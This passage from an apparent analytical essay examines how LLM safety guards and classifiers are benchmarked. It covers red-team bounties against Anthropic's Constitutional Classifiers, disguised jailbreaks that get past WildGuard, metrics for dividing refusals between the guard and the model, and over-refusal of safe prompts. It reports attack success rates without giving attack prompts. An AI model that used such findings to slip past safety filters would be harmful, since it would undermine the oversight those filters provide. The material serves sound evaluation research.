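Anthropic has gone further than most developers in publishing results for a complete guarded system. Its Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company trains them on synthetic examples generated from a written policy called a constitution. Their main purpose is to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past the safeguards on most questions in a field.

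Sharma and colleagues tested two versions. For the first, they invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked on all ten target questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, which made it impractical to deploy.

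The second version used smaller classifiers and a policy that covered only chemical weapons. Used with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it blocked 95% of a set of synthetic jailbreak attempts, while the same model without classifiers blocked 14%. On 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refused conversations. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

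In the tests by Sharma and colleagues, people spent thousands of hours attacking a version that refused 44% of traffic, while the usable version, which refused almost nobody, faced automated attacks. The first version's resistance to human attack and the second's low refusal rate therefore don't describe a single system. In a later account of the first generation, Anthropic also mentions one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty, although the paper reported none from the programme it describes.

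Sharma and colleagues found that, in the most serious reports, human attackers had mainly exploited weaknesses in how the grading model awarded points. They think many high-scoring answers were much less helpful than an unrestricted model's. A system's measured failure rate can therefore be too high as well as too low.

In the successor paper, Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. They define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that obtains sufficiently detailed harmful answers to more than five of eight target questions.

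| System | Computing cost of the safeguards (previous generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The refusal figure for the final system comes from traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026. Anthropic ran the classifiers in "shadow" mode, so they recorded what they would have blocked without blocking it. This method works well for measuring refusals on realistic requests, but it can't show how users would have reacted to a refusal or whether they would have rephrased and succeeded.

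The drop in compute is large whichever baseline is used. The "40x" reduction in the paper's abstract is relative to the single classifier that reads the whole exchange, which uses the most compute of the four. Relative to the previous generation, the reduction is about 29-fold. The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues contrast a refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier paper's 0.38%, but in their own comparison the previous generation refused only 0.073% of requests, and the two intermediate versions refused fewer than the final one.

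The security results favour the final system, but they rest on too few events to prove that it is harder to break. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 such vulnerabilities. If attempts were independent, a system with that same rate would still show one or none about 12% of the time.

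The target model also changed. The previous generation protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the two intermediate versions protected Opus 4, and the final system protected Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the change from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 matters little because the classifiers provide most of the resistance to attacks. They also changed the rewards and the questions between rounds. After the paid participants had found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, experts outside the bounty programme found some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

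## The case for testing both and separating their contributions

In Anthropic's comparison of four guarded systems, both the classifiers and the Claude model behind them changed, so the attack results alone can't show which change caused any improvement. Any system score has this weakness, because a refusal counts the same whichever component produced it.

An isolated test has the opposite weakness, because it can't show what installing the guard would change.

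Supporters of a third approach would run both kinds of test on the same inputs and record each component's decisions separately. Mozilla.ai, for one, argues in *From Evaluation to Guardrails* that evaluating guards is as important as evaluating the models they protect.

### Every target, with and without every guard

The design is a grid with one row for each target model and one column for each guard, plus a column with no guard. The evaluator runs the same harmful requests and ordinary tasks in every cell. For each input, they log the guard's verdict, the target model's answer if it produced one, and what the user finally received.

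*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) comes close to this design. Embodied agents are models that control robots or other machines in homes and workplaces. The benchmark tests six guardrails with two agent models, using five kinds of attack and safe instructions. It reports how often attacks get past the guardrail and how often they end in a hazard, which shows the failures of both the component and the system. For safe instructions, it reports false positives and completed tasks. It also reports delay relative to the unguarded agent.

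*StepGuard* (2026) also tests guards both ways, first scoring their labels on recorded agent runs and then placing each guard in a live agent loop. By default, every live test uses the same agent, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so differences in the results come from the guards. Testing with only one agent doesn't show whether the guards would rank the same with another.

With separate logs, an evaluator can calculate the guard share:

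guard share = guard blocks / (guard blocks + target-model refusals).

The two counts can't overlap when a block replaces the model's answer. If an input guard blocks a prompt, the product sends a stock refusal and the target model never sees the prompt, so the model can't also refuse it.

An output guard acts after the target model has written an answer, which may itself be a refusal. The user sees only one message, but the evaluator should keep the hidden answer so that the guard doesn't get credit for stopping something the target model had already declined. In a long agent task, the target model may refuse one step and the guard may block another, so the evaluator needs a rule, such as counting only the event that ended the run. If a flag sends the request to a different model, as with Fable 5, the flag isn't a refusal.

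### Guard share and the change from the baseline

Guard share is the proportion of refusals that came from the guard. It doesn't show how many harmful answers the guard prevented. Measuring that requires comparing the results with the no-guard baseline.

Suppose a developer tries the same invented guard, which flags 150 of 200 unsafe prompts, with two target models. Each model declines 35 of the 50 prompts that the guard misses and answers the other 15 harmfully. The models differ only in how they would have treated the 150 prompts that the guard blocked.

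| | Target model A | Target model B |
|---|---|---|
| Guard blocks | 150 | 150 |
| Target-model refusals | 35 | 35 |
| Guard share | 81% | 81% |
| Harmful answers with the guard | 15 (7.5%) | 15 (7.5%) |
| Harmful answers without the guard | 30 (15%) | 135 (67.5%) |
| Reduction in attack success rate | 7.5 points | 60 points |

The guard's recall, the attack success rate and the guard share are the same for both models. Only the baseline shows that the guard prevents eight times as many successful attacks on model B as on model A.

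The same comparison works for ordinary tasks. If the guard blocks 40 safe tasks and the target model would have failed 5 of them anyway, the guard reduces the number of completed tasks by 35.

Guard share also favours the component that acts first, because an input guard gets credit for every request that both components would have refused. To correct for this, the evaluator can check the baseline log for how the target model handled each blocked request without a guard.

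Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, made this kind of comparison for four text guards and three monitors that read the target model's internal activations. Karne took 647 harmful requests, prepared three wordings of each with the same intent, and sampled eight answers to every version from Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT. A request counted as answered if the model complied at least once. Karne set each monitor to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, then measured its recall separately on the requests the model answered and those it refused.

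With the wording that Gemma answered most often (340 of the 647 requests), Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of the requests that Gemma refused and 4% of those it answered. WildGuard caught 63% and 47%, and gpt-oss-safeguard 63% and 55%. All seven monitors caught a larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. A single recall figure for all 647 requests would hide this difference, because it counts every catch equally whether or not Gemma refused the request.

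When a classifier catches a request the target model would refuse anyway, it prevents no additional harm with that model. Karne writes that such a catch "adds nothing", but this goes too far as advice to a developer. The redundant catch saves the cost of running the target model, and it may become useful if the developer later switches to a less cautious model. A benchmark should report redundant catches separately rather than discard them.

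### Zhang and colleagues' three conditions

In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured guard share directly. They placed WildGuard in front of two open-weight models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, and used 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench in each cell of the grid. WildGuard's blocks produced a fixed refusal message, so the software could count them by exact match. GPT-5-mini judged whether the remaining responses were refusals.

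The researchers used open-weight models for this part of the study partly because a vendor's own filter can be a third source of refusals. When they sent one set of attacks to Claude Sonnet 4.6 through Anthropic's service, 82–93% of the responses came back empty, which their scoring rules count as refusals. An evaluator who attributed all of those refusals to the target model would miscalculate guard share and couldn't detect the error from the formula.

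They tested three conditions:

- The harmful text reached the target model but never reached WildGuard.
- WildGuard read the prompt that the attacker sent, in which the request was disguised.
- The evaluator gave WildGuard a plain version of the request, while the target model still received the disguised one. No deployed guard would have that plain version.

| What WildGuard read | Guard blocks per 100 | Target-model refusals per 100 | Guard share | Reduction in attack success rate |
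|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the harmful text | 0 | 36–91 | 0% | 1 point |
| The prompt as sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% | 9–20 points |
| A plain version from the evaluator | 98 | about 1 | 99% | 38–59 points |

The 1-point reductions in the top row must be noise, since a guard that doesn't block or change anything can't prevent harm. The top row also isn't perfectly comparable to the other two, because its requests were plainly written. The other two rows are directly comparable because they use the same guard, target models, attacks and grader, and differ only in the text given to WildGuard.

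A published table could describe all three conditions as "WildGuard in front of InternVL3-8B". A reader who saw only the bottom row, with its attack success rate of 1%, would conclude that the guard had stopped almost all the attacks. With the prompt as sent, the rate was between 25% and 48%.

A system score can hide a guard that blocks nothing. When WildGuard received none of the harmful text, InternVL3 still refused 91 of 100 requests on its own. GuardReasoner-VL, which did receive the text, brought total refusals to 100. The two systems look similar if one counts only refusals, but GuardReasoner-VL blocked 99 requests and WildGuard blocked none. The choice of guard mattered much more with Pixtral, a target model that refuses less readily. GuardReasoner-VL reduced its attack success rate from 60% to 2%, while WildGuard left it at 59%.

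### Prevented harm and blocked ordinary requests

A higher guard share for WildGuard didn't always come with a larger reduction in attack success. When WildGuard read the prompt as sent, its guard share was highest, at 45%, where it reduced attack success least, by 9 points. Its largest reduction, 20 points, came with a share of 41%.

Across the four combinations of target model and disguise, WildGuard blocked 116 of 400 attacks, and the number of harmful answers fell by 59. So about half of the attacks it blocked wouldn't have drawn a harmful answer from the target model even without it.

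The gap was wider when the requests were plainly written and WildGuard could read them. It blocked all 100 with either target model, for a guard share of 100%. But the attack success rate fell by only 5 points with InternVL3, from 5% to zero, and by 45 points with Pixtral. Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 of the same requests and didn't change InternVL3's attack success rate, though it reduced Pixtral's by 36 points.

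Those reductions need a matching check on ordinary traffic. Zhang and colleagues ran their guards on two sets of safe prompts from OR-Bench, treating one as ordinary traffic and the other as a deliberately difficult test.

| Guard, reading plain text | Harmful requests blocked | Difficult safe prompts blocked | Ordinary prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100 of 100 | 78 of 100 | 13 of 100 |
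| Llama Guard 3 | 81 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 99 of 100 | 76 of 100 | 14 of 100 |

WildGuard prevented about five harmful answers per 100 plain attacks when placed in front of InternVL3, but it also blocked 13 of every 100 ordinary requests. Few developers would accept this tradeoff, since most products receive far more ordinary requests than attacks. They might accept WildGuard with Pixtral if a harmful answer did enough damage. However, OR-Bench was designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, so even its easier prompts may trigger more false alarms than real traffic would.

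The check on safe prompts also explains the 0% condition. When the text didn't reach WildGuard or Llama Guard 3, neither guard blocked any of 300 inputs, whether harmful, difficult or ordinary. The cause was the missing text rather than poor classification, so changing the threshold would not have helped.

The paper's main limitation is how it defines guard share. Zhang and colleagues stress that the measure divides up a system's refusals and doesn't measure the harm prevented. A guard with a share of zero may sit in front of a model that is safe without it.

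The share also depends on how the grader treats mixed answers. Some responses counted as target-model refusals began by refusing and then partly complied, including 13 of the 34 in one InternVL3 cell. Excluding those 13 would raise WildGuard's share of the refusals from 45% to 57%. A share based on 62 refusals also has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

The evidence for a realistic benefit is weaker than the evidence that the third condition inflates it. The researchers compared WildGuard and two other defences with the baseline in 12 cells, four per defence, where each defence read only what the attacker sent. Only three reductions remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. A defence that paraphrases prompts must account for two of these, since it cut one kind of attack from about 60% to 2% with both target models, so at most one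 was WildGuard's. But when the researchers collected all the data again, WildGuard's reductions in the same four cells were 14 to 28 points. WildGuard's benefit is unlikely to be chance because it appeared in all four cells both times, but its size is uncertain.

The researchers devised the analysis after collecting the first data, which makes it easier to find a pattern by accident. To reduce this risk, they registered two predictions and tested them on 20 new cells, and both held. However, they tested guard share under different reading conditions with only one guard, two target models and two kinds of disguise, so the exact percentages shouldn't be applied to other products.

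### What it means to remove a guard

A no-guard baseline is simple to define when a single guard either blocks each prompt or passes it on unchanged, because removing that guard has the same effect as replacing it with one that labels every prompt "safe". In a system with several stages, evaluators who remove one must also decide what to do with the inputs it would have handled.

In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) studied BARBICAN, a gateway that their own research group built to screen requests from AI agents to outside tools. Early stages handle clear cases and send borderline inputs to a classifier. If the classifier doesn't clear an input, the gateway blocks it by default. In a test of 25,000 prompts, 7,453 reached the classifier.

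They switched the classifier off in three ways:

| What happens to the borderline inputs | Decisions that change |
|---|---|
| The policy stage allows them, though a later check may still block them | 674 |
| The gateway leaves them unresolved, so most remain blocked | 135 |
| The gateway uses its own fallback and treats them as malicious | 12 |

A conventional report might credit the classifier with any of these figures, so the researchers also left it running but replaced every verdict with "safe", and then every verdict with "malicious". The outcomes differed for only 152 inputs, all of them attacks. No classifier in that position could therefore change more than 152 decisions, and even a perfect one couldn't release any safe request that the gateway had wrongly blocked.

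When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş put a much stronger classifier in that position, only 16 decisions changed, compared with 1,015 when they used it at an earlier stage. Testing the classifier alone would correctly show that it was better, but in the later position the surrounding rules left its output with almost no effect on the outcome.

BARBICAN may be an extreme case. About 97% of the borderline inputs that reached its classifier were attacks, and the project's own generator produced 20,519 of the 25,000 prompts. In a simulated system made from public classifiers, where attacks and safe requests were nearly balanced at that stage, removing the classifier and fixing its verdict gave similar estimates of its contribution. Readers of a benchmark can't tell which case applies unless the evaluator reports what happened to the traffic. The two researchers reviewed evaluations of 19 layered defences.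 Of these, 16 measured contributions by removing or isolating components, and only one fully stated what happened to the inputs when a component was removed.

### A record to publish with the scores

General guidance on evaluation doesn't yet fill this gap. In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* notes that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations are only starting to appear. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) puts safeguard testing outside its scope. The problem extends well beyond guards. *Evaluation Cards* describes a monitoring tool that revealed systematic gaps in what evaluators report across 101,843 results from 635 benchmarks.

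Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards* is a good starting point for isolated tests. Besides the matching rules described earlier, its record can include the fact that a guard's maker trained it on the test dataset, and it shows a missing score as a dash instead of a zero. A benchmark that also tests systems needs more fields in its record.

The record below is a synthesis of these reporting rules and the experiments above, not an established standard.

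| Field | What to publish | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Every guard, target model and filter, in the order they run | A classifier's position can limit its effect |
| Versions | Exact versions, or test dates for hosted services | A hosted model or filter can change without notice |
| What the guard reads | The exact input it received, including any part that the software dropped | WildGuard's share went from 41–45% to 99% when this changed |
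| Policy | The full definition of unsafe content and the prompt template | A guard can apply only the rules it receives |
| Operating point | The threshold, and the false positive rate on a named set of safe prompts | Two guards may differ only in how readily they flag |
| Action after a flag | Block, retry, second check or transfer to another model | Only some flags become refusals |
| Baseline | Results without the guard, and what happened to the inputs it would have handled | The same classifier's removal changed 12, 135 or 674 decisions |
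| Grader | The grader's version and instructions, and its rule for mixed answers | One guard share could be 45% or 57% |

Recording what the guard reads prevents a mistake that is easy to make in software. Zhang and colleagues examined the code of four other test programs and a widely used benchmark. The benchmark stores the original request next to the version the attacker sends without marking which is which, so an evaluator could easily give a guard the wrong one. The researchers found no published results from those projects that this mistake had inflated, but they demonstrated one case in their own experiments. Storing the two texts in separate, clearly labelled fields would fix the problem.

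Evaluators could publish response counts with the record. For each cell, Zhang and colleagues divide the responses into guard blocks, refusals, harmful answers, mixed answers that both refuse and cause harm, and answers that do neither. Readers can then calculate the guard share under their own rule for mixed answers. The same counts for ordinary tasks, and the number completed, would show how much the guard interferes with ordinary use.

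### Combinations, cost and the choice of target

Simple input guards don't require running the whole grid, whose size is the obvious objection to testing both. The grid has 80 cells in the earlier example of 15 guards and five target models. But if a guard either blocks a prompt or passes it on unchanged, its verdict doesn't depend on the target model. In Zhang and colleagues' first set of data, WildGuard blocked 28 prompts with one disguise and 30 with the other, regardless of the target model.

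An evaluator can run each guard once and each unguarded target model once, then combine their logs prompt by prompt. That takes 20 passes through the test set instead of 80. Karne used this approach, counting a request as a leak when the monitor missed it and the target model answered it.

Running five baselines instead of all 80 cells can save a lot of money. At the prices Zhang and colleagues report, one unguarded query to Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about 2.2 cents. At that rate, with 2,000 prompts per cell, target-model fees would be about $3,500 for all 80 cells and about $220 for five baseline runs. The guards and the grader cost extra in both cases. Separating the refusals adds little to the cost because the evaluator can reread stored responses.

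Even with this shortcut, the evaluator must run an output guard once per target model, because the guard takes each model's own answers as input. The evaluator can still reuse stored answers for this. The shortcut fails in conversations, agent tasks and tests with adaptive attackers, where each guard changes the inputs that follow. Logs from separate runs then can't be combined, so every combination needs its own run. These tests are among the most realistic, but they also require the most computation for a full grid.

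Using several safeguards in one product makes the problem worse. Seven safeguards can form 127 combinations, and testing each one separately doesn't reliably show how a combination will behave, because their mistakes may overlap. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards separately and estimated that together they would refuse 60% of safe requests. The assembled system refused 83%. A developer could test the complete system, the unguarded model, and the system with each safeguard removed in turn. For seven safeguards, that means testing nine versions, though these tests would miss some interactions between safeguards.

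A harder objection is that results from even a complete grid apply only to the targets and attacks tested. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a safeguard's strength depends on the particular combination of safeguards, attacker and target model. In their experiments, a guard reduced one automated attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but 19% of attempts with another method succeeded. With a more cautious target model, too few attacks succeeded for precise measurement. Their target models date from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current products, but a benchmark that uses only very safe models will also have too few successful attacks.

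The effect of the same protection varies just as much among newer models. *Alignment Is Local* (2026) reports attack success rates for agents that operate computer interfaces, with and without one guardrail.

| Target model | Without the guardrail | With the guardrail | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 76.7% | 37.2% | 39.5 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.1% | 14.5% | 25.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.7% | 23.8% | 9.9 points |

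The guardrail removed about half of the successful attacks on Qwen, nearly two-thirds of those on GPT and less than a third of those on Claude. A developer couldn't predict the result for a fourth model from either the percentage-point reductions or the proportional ones. The rate of unnecessary refusals was at most 2.2% for all three models, so the guardrail didn't achieve the larger reductions by refusing nearly everything.

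A general benchmark can reduce this problem by including at least one cautious and one compliant target model and publishing the results for each separately. A developer who has already chosen a target model should test with that model.

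## Whether testing a classifier alone makes the comparison fair

An isolated test removes the target model and gives every guard the same texts, but other conditions can still differ. The evaluator has to choose a prompt template and sometimes a policy for each guard, decide which answers count as "unsafe", and set or accept an operating point. The guards' makers have also trained them for different tasks on different data. Supporters of isolated tests conclude that the higher score belongs to the better guard, but these choices and differences in training may also affect the scores.

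Harsh and colleagues published enough figures from their benchmark for a reader to recalculate parts of it, which makes it good for checking the claim. The three researchers, at the company Domyn, ran 14 downloadable guards on 79,331 texts in eight categories of harm and ranked the guards by recall. Of the texts, 54.7% are labeled unsafe.

### First place or tenth

Qwen Guard, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3Guard family, answers "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". The benchmark has only two labels, so someone had to decide which one "controversial" would count as.

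| "Controversial" counts as | Recall | Precision | F1 | Rank by recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 83.97% | 68.79% | 75.63% | 1st |
| Safe | 46.75% | 89.12% | 61.33% | 10th |

Harsh and colleagues chose the first row and reported both. They argue that a live product has to either block or allow a text, and that missing harmful content is worse than flagging safe content.

The 20-point drop in precision understates the increase in false positives. The false positive rate, calculated from the published figures, rises from about 7% to about 46%, so the top-ranked guard flags nearly half of the safe texts.

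The same arithmetic shows roughly what "controversial" means in practice. Of the texts that Qwen Guard classified as unsafe, 89% were unsafe by the dataset's labels. The share was about 53% for "controversial" and about 26% for "safe". "Controversial" therefore looks like a real middle category, and a product could send those texts to a second check, as Anthropic does with flags from its first classifier. Whoever forces them into "safe" or "unsafe" is in effect choosing the guard's operating point.

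Counting "controversial" as safe would instead improve Qwen Guard's score on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which Harsh and colleagues also report. This metric measures how well a guard's labels agree with the dataset's, taking both safe and unsafe texts into account. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Qwen Guard ranks fifth with 0.40. The change would raise its score to about 0.44 and move it up to second, narrowly ahead of Granite Guardian.

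Another odd result of ranking by recall is that PoliteGuard, an Intel model that classifies text by politeness, came ninth, above ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4. The researchers had counted "impolite" as unsafe. PoliteGuard flagged 59% of the unsafe texts but also about 54% of the safe ones, and its correlation with the dataset's labels was 0.05.

### Deciding what the right answer is

The test set's own labels need a mapping too. Most of the texts come from RealToxicityPrompts, the web collection mentioned earlier, whose automatic toxicity scores run from 0 to 1. Harsh and colleagues count a text as unsafe if its highest score is above 0.5. They also tried other cut-offs, with these F1 scores for the five guards that have the highest recall:

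| Guard | Cut-off 0.3 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 81.9% | 75.6% | 49.4% |
| Nemotron Safety | 75.6% | 76.1% | 52.5% |
| WildGuard | 73.9% | 73.4% | 53.1% |
| MD-Judge | 71.5% | 72.0% | 54.3% |
| Granite Guardian | 69.2% | 72.6% | 55.3% |

They conclude that the rankings are stable. That holds for the top three by recall, but the order of these five guards by F1 reverses completely between the lowest and highest cut-offs. This is partly because the share of unsafe texts falls from about 91% to 24%, which lowers the F1 of guards that flag a lot. They also justify the 0.5 cut-off by saying that F1 peaks there, but in their results all five guards have their highest F1 at 0.4.

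Another problem with the scores is that each one averages the toxicity of a prompt and of the text that follows it, while Harsh and colleagues list as a limitation that they tested only prompts, not responses. If the guards received only the prompts, some texts count as unsafe because of words the guards never received.

The difficulty remains when people label the data. ToxicChat, one of the three datasets in the Artificial Analysis comparison, has separate human labels for toxicity and for jailbreak attempts. An audit in *CourtGuard* (2026) found that merging the two into a single safe-or-unsafe label creates systematic disagreement, especially where the chatbot had refused the jailbreak. In those cases the attempt was hostile but the exchange did no harm, so a guard that judges intent will disagree with one that judges outcomes, and the merged label can match only one of them.

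### The guard that missed three-quarters of the unsafe texts

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard came thirteenth in the Domyn benchmark, with a recall of 24.86%. It is the largest model in the comparison, at 20 billion parameters, and Harsh and colleagues use its result as evidence that larger guards aren't safer.

This guard reads a policy that the customer writes, so readers need to know which policy it received. In their appendix, the researchers say only that they used policy prompts specific to their harm categories, which they derived from NIST's risk framework. They don't print the prompts or explain whether the guard judged each text against all eight categories or only the one assigned to it. If the guard used only the assigned category, a threat that it would have recognised as harassment could count as a miss.

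Other evaluations give very different impressions of the model:

- OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives an accuracy of 43.6% for the 20-billion-parameter version on an internal test. OpenAI supplied several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model got every policy right. With ten policies and independent errors, a model that was right 92% of the time on each would score about 43%.
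- *PAM* (2025), which presents a method for training moderation filters, lists F1 scores between 0.69 and 0.93 for the same version on seven public benchmarks, including HarmBench and BeaverTails.
- Artificial Analysis ran both sizes of the model on its three datasets with a policy it wrote and published in full.

The OpenAI figure can't confirm or contradict the Domyn result, because it is an all-or-nothing accuracy over several policies rather than a recall. The Artificial Analysis scores don't settle whether the Domyn result is right either, since they are based on a different policy, different texts and a different metric.

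The *PAM* figures are more informative. BeaverTails is a set of human-labelled conversations, and on the part of it that Harsh and colleagues kept, gpt-oss-safeguard caught 36% of the unsafe texts. *PAM* reports an F1 of 0.69 for the same guard on BeaverTails, which requires a recall of at least about 53% even with no false alarms. The guard must therefore have caught a considerably larger share of the unsafe items in the *PAM* test, though that test may have used a different selection or shown the guard the responses as well.

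The choice of texts clearly explains part of the low overall recall. The guard caught 81% of the HarmBench prompts and 83% of those from StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, but only 20% of the unsafe texts from RealToxicityPrompts, which supplies nearly three-quarters of all the unsafe texts. However, the choice of texts can't fully explain the low recall, because eight of the other guards caught more than 80% of the BeaverTails texts.

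The unpublished policy is a plausible cause of the rest. The Artificial Analysis policy, for example, doesn't cover profanity, so a guard following it should let swearing through. In the Domyn benchmark, gpt-oss-safeguard caught 9% of the profane texts. Without the wording of the policy it was given, readers can't tell whether it failed to follow that policy or the policy was too narrow.

The prompt format is another possible explanation. OpenAI's model card, *gpt oss safeguard 120b*, warns that the models won't work correctly outside the response format OpenAI trained them on. Harsh and colleagues mention default configurations but not this format. A complete mismatch seems unlikely because the results on HarmBench and StrongREJECT were good, but a partial one is possible. The model may also be weak on this material. Rerunning the test with a published policy and the documented format would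 distinguish between these explanations.

The same benchmark contains a clearer case of a changed template. GuardReasoner normally writes out its reasoning first, but Harsh and colleagues gave it a simplified prompt that asked for a single word, and it came tenth with a recall of 51%. They don't report its results with its normal prompt, so the effect of the simplified prompt is unknown.

### Four ways to set up a guard

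Artificial Analysis handled the problem more openly. Because it followed each maker's documentation, its 15 models fall into four groups:

| Group | Models | What the evaluator supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Native | Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 3 and 4, Nemotron 3 and 3.5 Content Safety, OpenAI's moderation service | Only the test prompt |
| Vendor template | WildGuard and two older Nemotron guards | The test prompt, placed in the maker's published template |
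| Bring your own policy | gpt-oss-safeguard (two sizes), Granite Guardian 4.1, ShieldGemma | A policy or criterion that the firm wrote |
| General-purpose model | gpt-oss (two sizes) | A short classifier instruction that the firm wrote |

This is fair in that it tests each product as its vendor intended, but the guards aren't doing the same task. The published template for one of the Nemotron guards has 23 categories, including profanity and political misinformation. The policy for gpt-oss-safeguard has neither, and instructs the model to treat anything outside its list as safe. Suppose a user swears at the chatbot while asking for help with a spreadsheet. The Nemotron guard should flag the message and gpt-oss-safeguard should let it through. Both would be following their instructions, but only one would match the dataset's label.

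Even the three policies the firm wrote differ. The criterion for Granite Guardian covers jailbreak attempts, but the policies for gpt-oss-safeguard and ShieldGemma don't mention them. Only the gpt-oss-safeguard policy includes worked examples. ShieldGemma's guideline also covers more than the four categories its maker advertises, and the firm points out that this makes the model's task broader rather than easier.

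Testers can't always make the comparison fair by giving every guard the same policy, because many guards can't accept one. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) described this problem in *Llama Guard*, the paper that introduced the first version of Meta's guard. On public test sets, they gave Llama Guard a brief description of each dataset's categories. The hosted services they compared it with had fixed categories and couldn't be given the dataset's.

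The mismatch also affected how Inan and colleagues scored individual categories on other people's datasets. Llama Guard had to distinguish one kind of harm from everything else, including other harms, while the hosted services only had to distinguish it from safe text. They warn that this can make the services' results look too good. Neither choice was careless, but this one favoured Llama Guard's competitors, while the earlier one favoured Llama Guard.

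*ShieldGemma* (2024) reports results for the same guard model on two test sets, with different instructions for each. For a dataset from OpenAI, the guard applied OpenAI's definitions of each harm, and Google then combined the answers. For ToxicChat, Google used the highest of the guard's scores for six harms under its own policy.

### Why a guard with a custom policy has no single score

An ordinary guard labels a text, while a guard with a custom policy also takes a policy as input, and its label is supposed to change when the policy does. The F1 score of a custom-policy guard therefore measures the model and the policy together.

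One worked example in the Artificial Analysis policy is a request for a steamy romance scene between two consenting adults, which the guard should label safe. Under the first Llama Guard policy, erotic text was inappropriate. A guard that can follow both policies should therefore give opposite answers to the same request, but a test set with one fixed label per text would count one of those correct answers as wrong.

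Meta trained its guard from the start to apply the policy given in the prompt. Inan and colleagues took unsafe examples, deleted the violated category from that policy, and changed the correct answer to "safe", so a guard that still flagged the text would not be following its instructions.

A better test of a classifier alone would use many policies, each with its own correct labels, and report the spread of results. OpenAI's internal test comes closest, though its all-or-nothing scoring hides which policies cause errors. Until such tests are common, a table should name the policy next to the model, because a score such as gpt-oss-safeguard's 24.86% depends on the policy used.

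### Different jobs in one ranking

*Poly-Guard* tests 19 guards on material drawn from more than 150 official policy documents in eight fields. These are some of the F1 scores for downloadable models and hosted products:

| Guard | Type | Messaging platforms | Finance | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | Downloadable model | 71.1% | 90.4% | 85.0% |
| WildGuard | Downloadable model | 76.0% | 86.5% | 80.2% |
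| ShieldGemma 9B | Downloadable model | 38.7% | 1.9% | 51.3% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrail | Hosted product | 39.1% | 64.1% | 80.2% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | Hosted product | 22.0% | 16.6% | 59.1% |
| Azure Content Safety | Hosted product | 20.2% | 0.0% | 3.3% |

Microsoft's Azure service caught none of the unsafe finance texts, which cover subjects such as insider trading and money laundering. Even a poor classifier for these subjects would catch a few by chance, so the service, as configured, most likely didn't check for them. The result is useful to a bank that needs a guard, but it is weak evidence of how well the service detects the content it was built for.

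The mismatch between task and test is sharper in BELLS, a benchmark from the research centre CeSIA. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) reports BELLS results for several specialised products, including Prompt Guard and LLM Guard, which detect jailbreaks and planted instructions. The researchers tested the products on both disguised and plain harmful requests. Prompt Guard and LLM Guard caught 0% of the plain requests in some of the most dangerous categories, including help with chemical or biological weapons.

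The makers of jailbreak detectors could reply that a plain question contains no jailbreak, so a detector is correct not to flag it. The researchers answer that a deployed misuse filter has to handle every kind of threat, and they encourage vendors to define the scope of their products more clearly. That is a good argument for a customer who plans to install only one filter, but it doesn't show that the detectors are poor at detecting jailbreaks. A customer could also install one alongside a guard that detects harmful content.

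BELLS also found that the detectors made mistakes at the task they were designed for. They flagged harmless questions, such as a request for a hot chocolate recipe, when these were set in a jailbreak template. This doesn't lower their score, because BELLS leaves disguised harmless prompts out of it. The score gives a quarter of its weight to disguised harmful prompts, a quarter to plain harmful ones and half to avoiding false alarms on plain harmless ones. The detectors do lose points for missing plain harmful prompts, which they weren't designed to catch. If the false-alarm part is simply the share of harmless prompts left alone, a product that flagged nothing would score 50%.

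### Training every model on the same data

Some researchers would go further and equalise the training. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares classifiers that run on ordinary processors with neural models that need a graphics card. Its main results cover only models that the researchers trained themselves on jailbreak data, which they consider the fair comparison. The results for ready-made guards are in an appendix.

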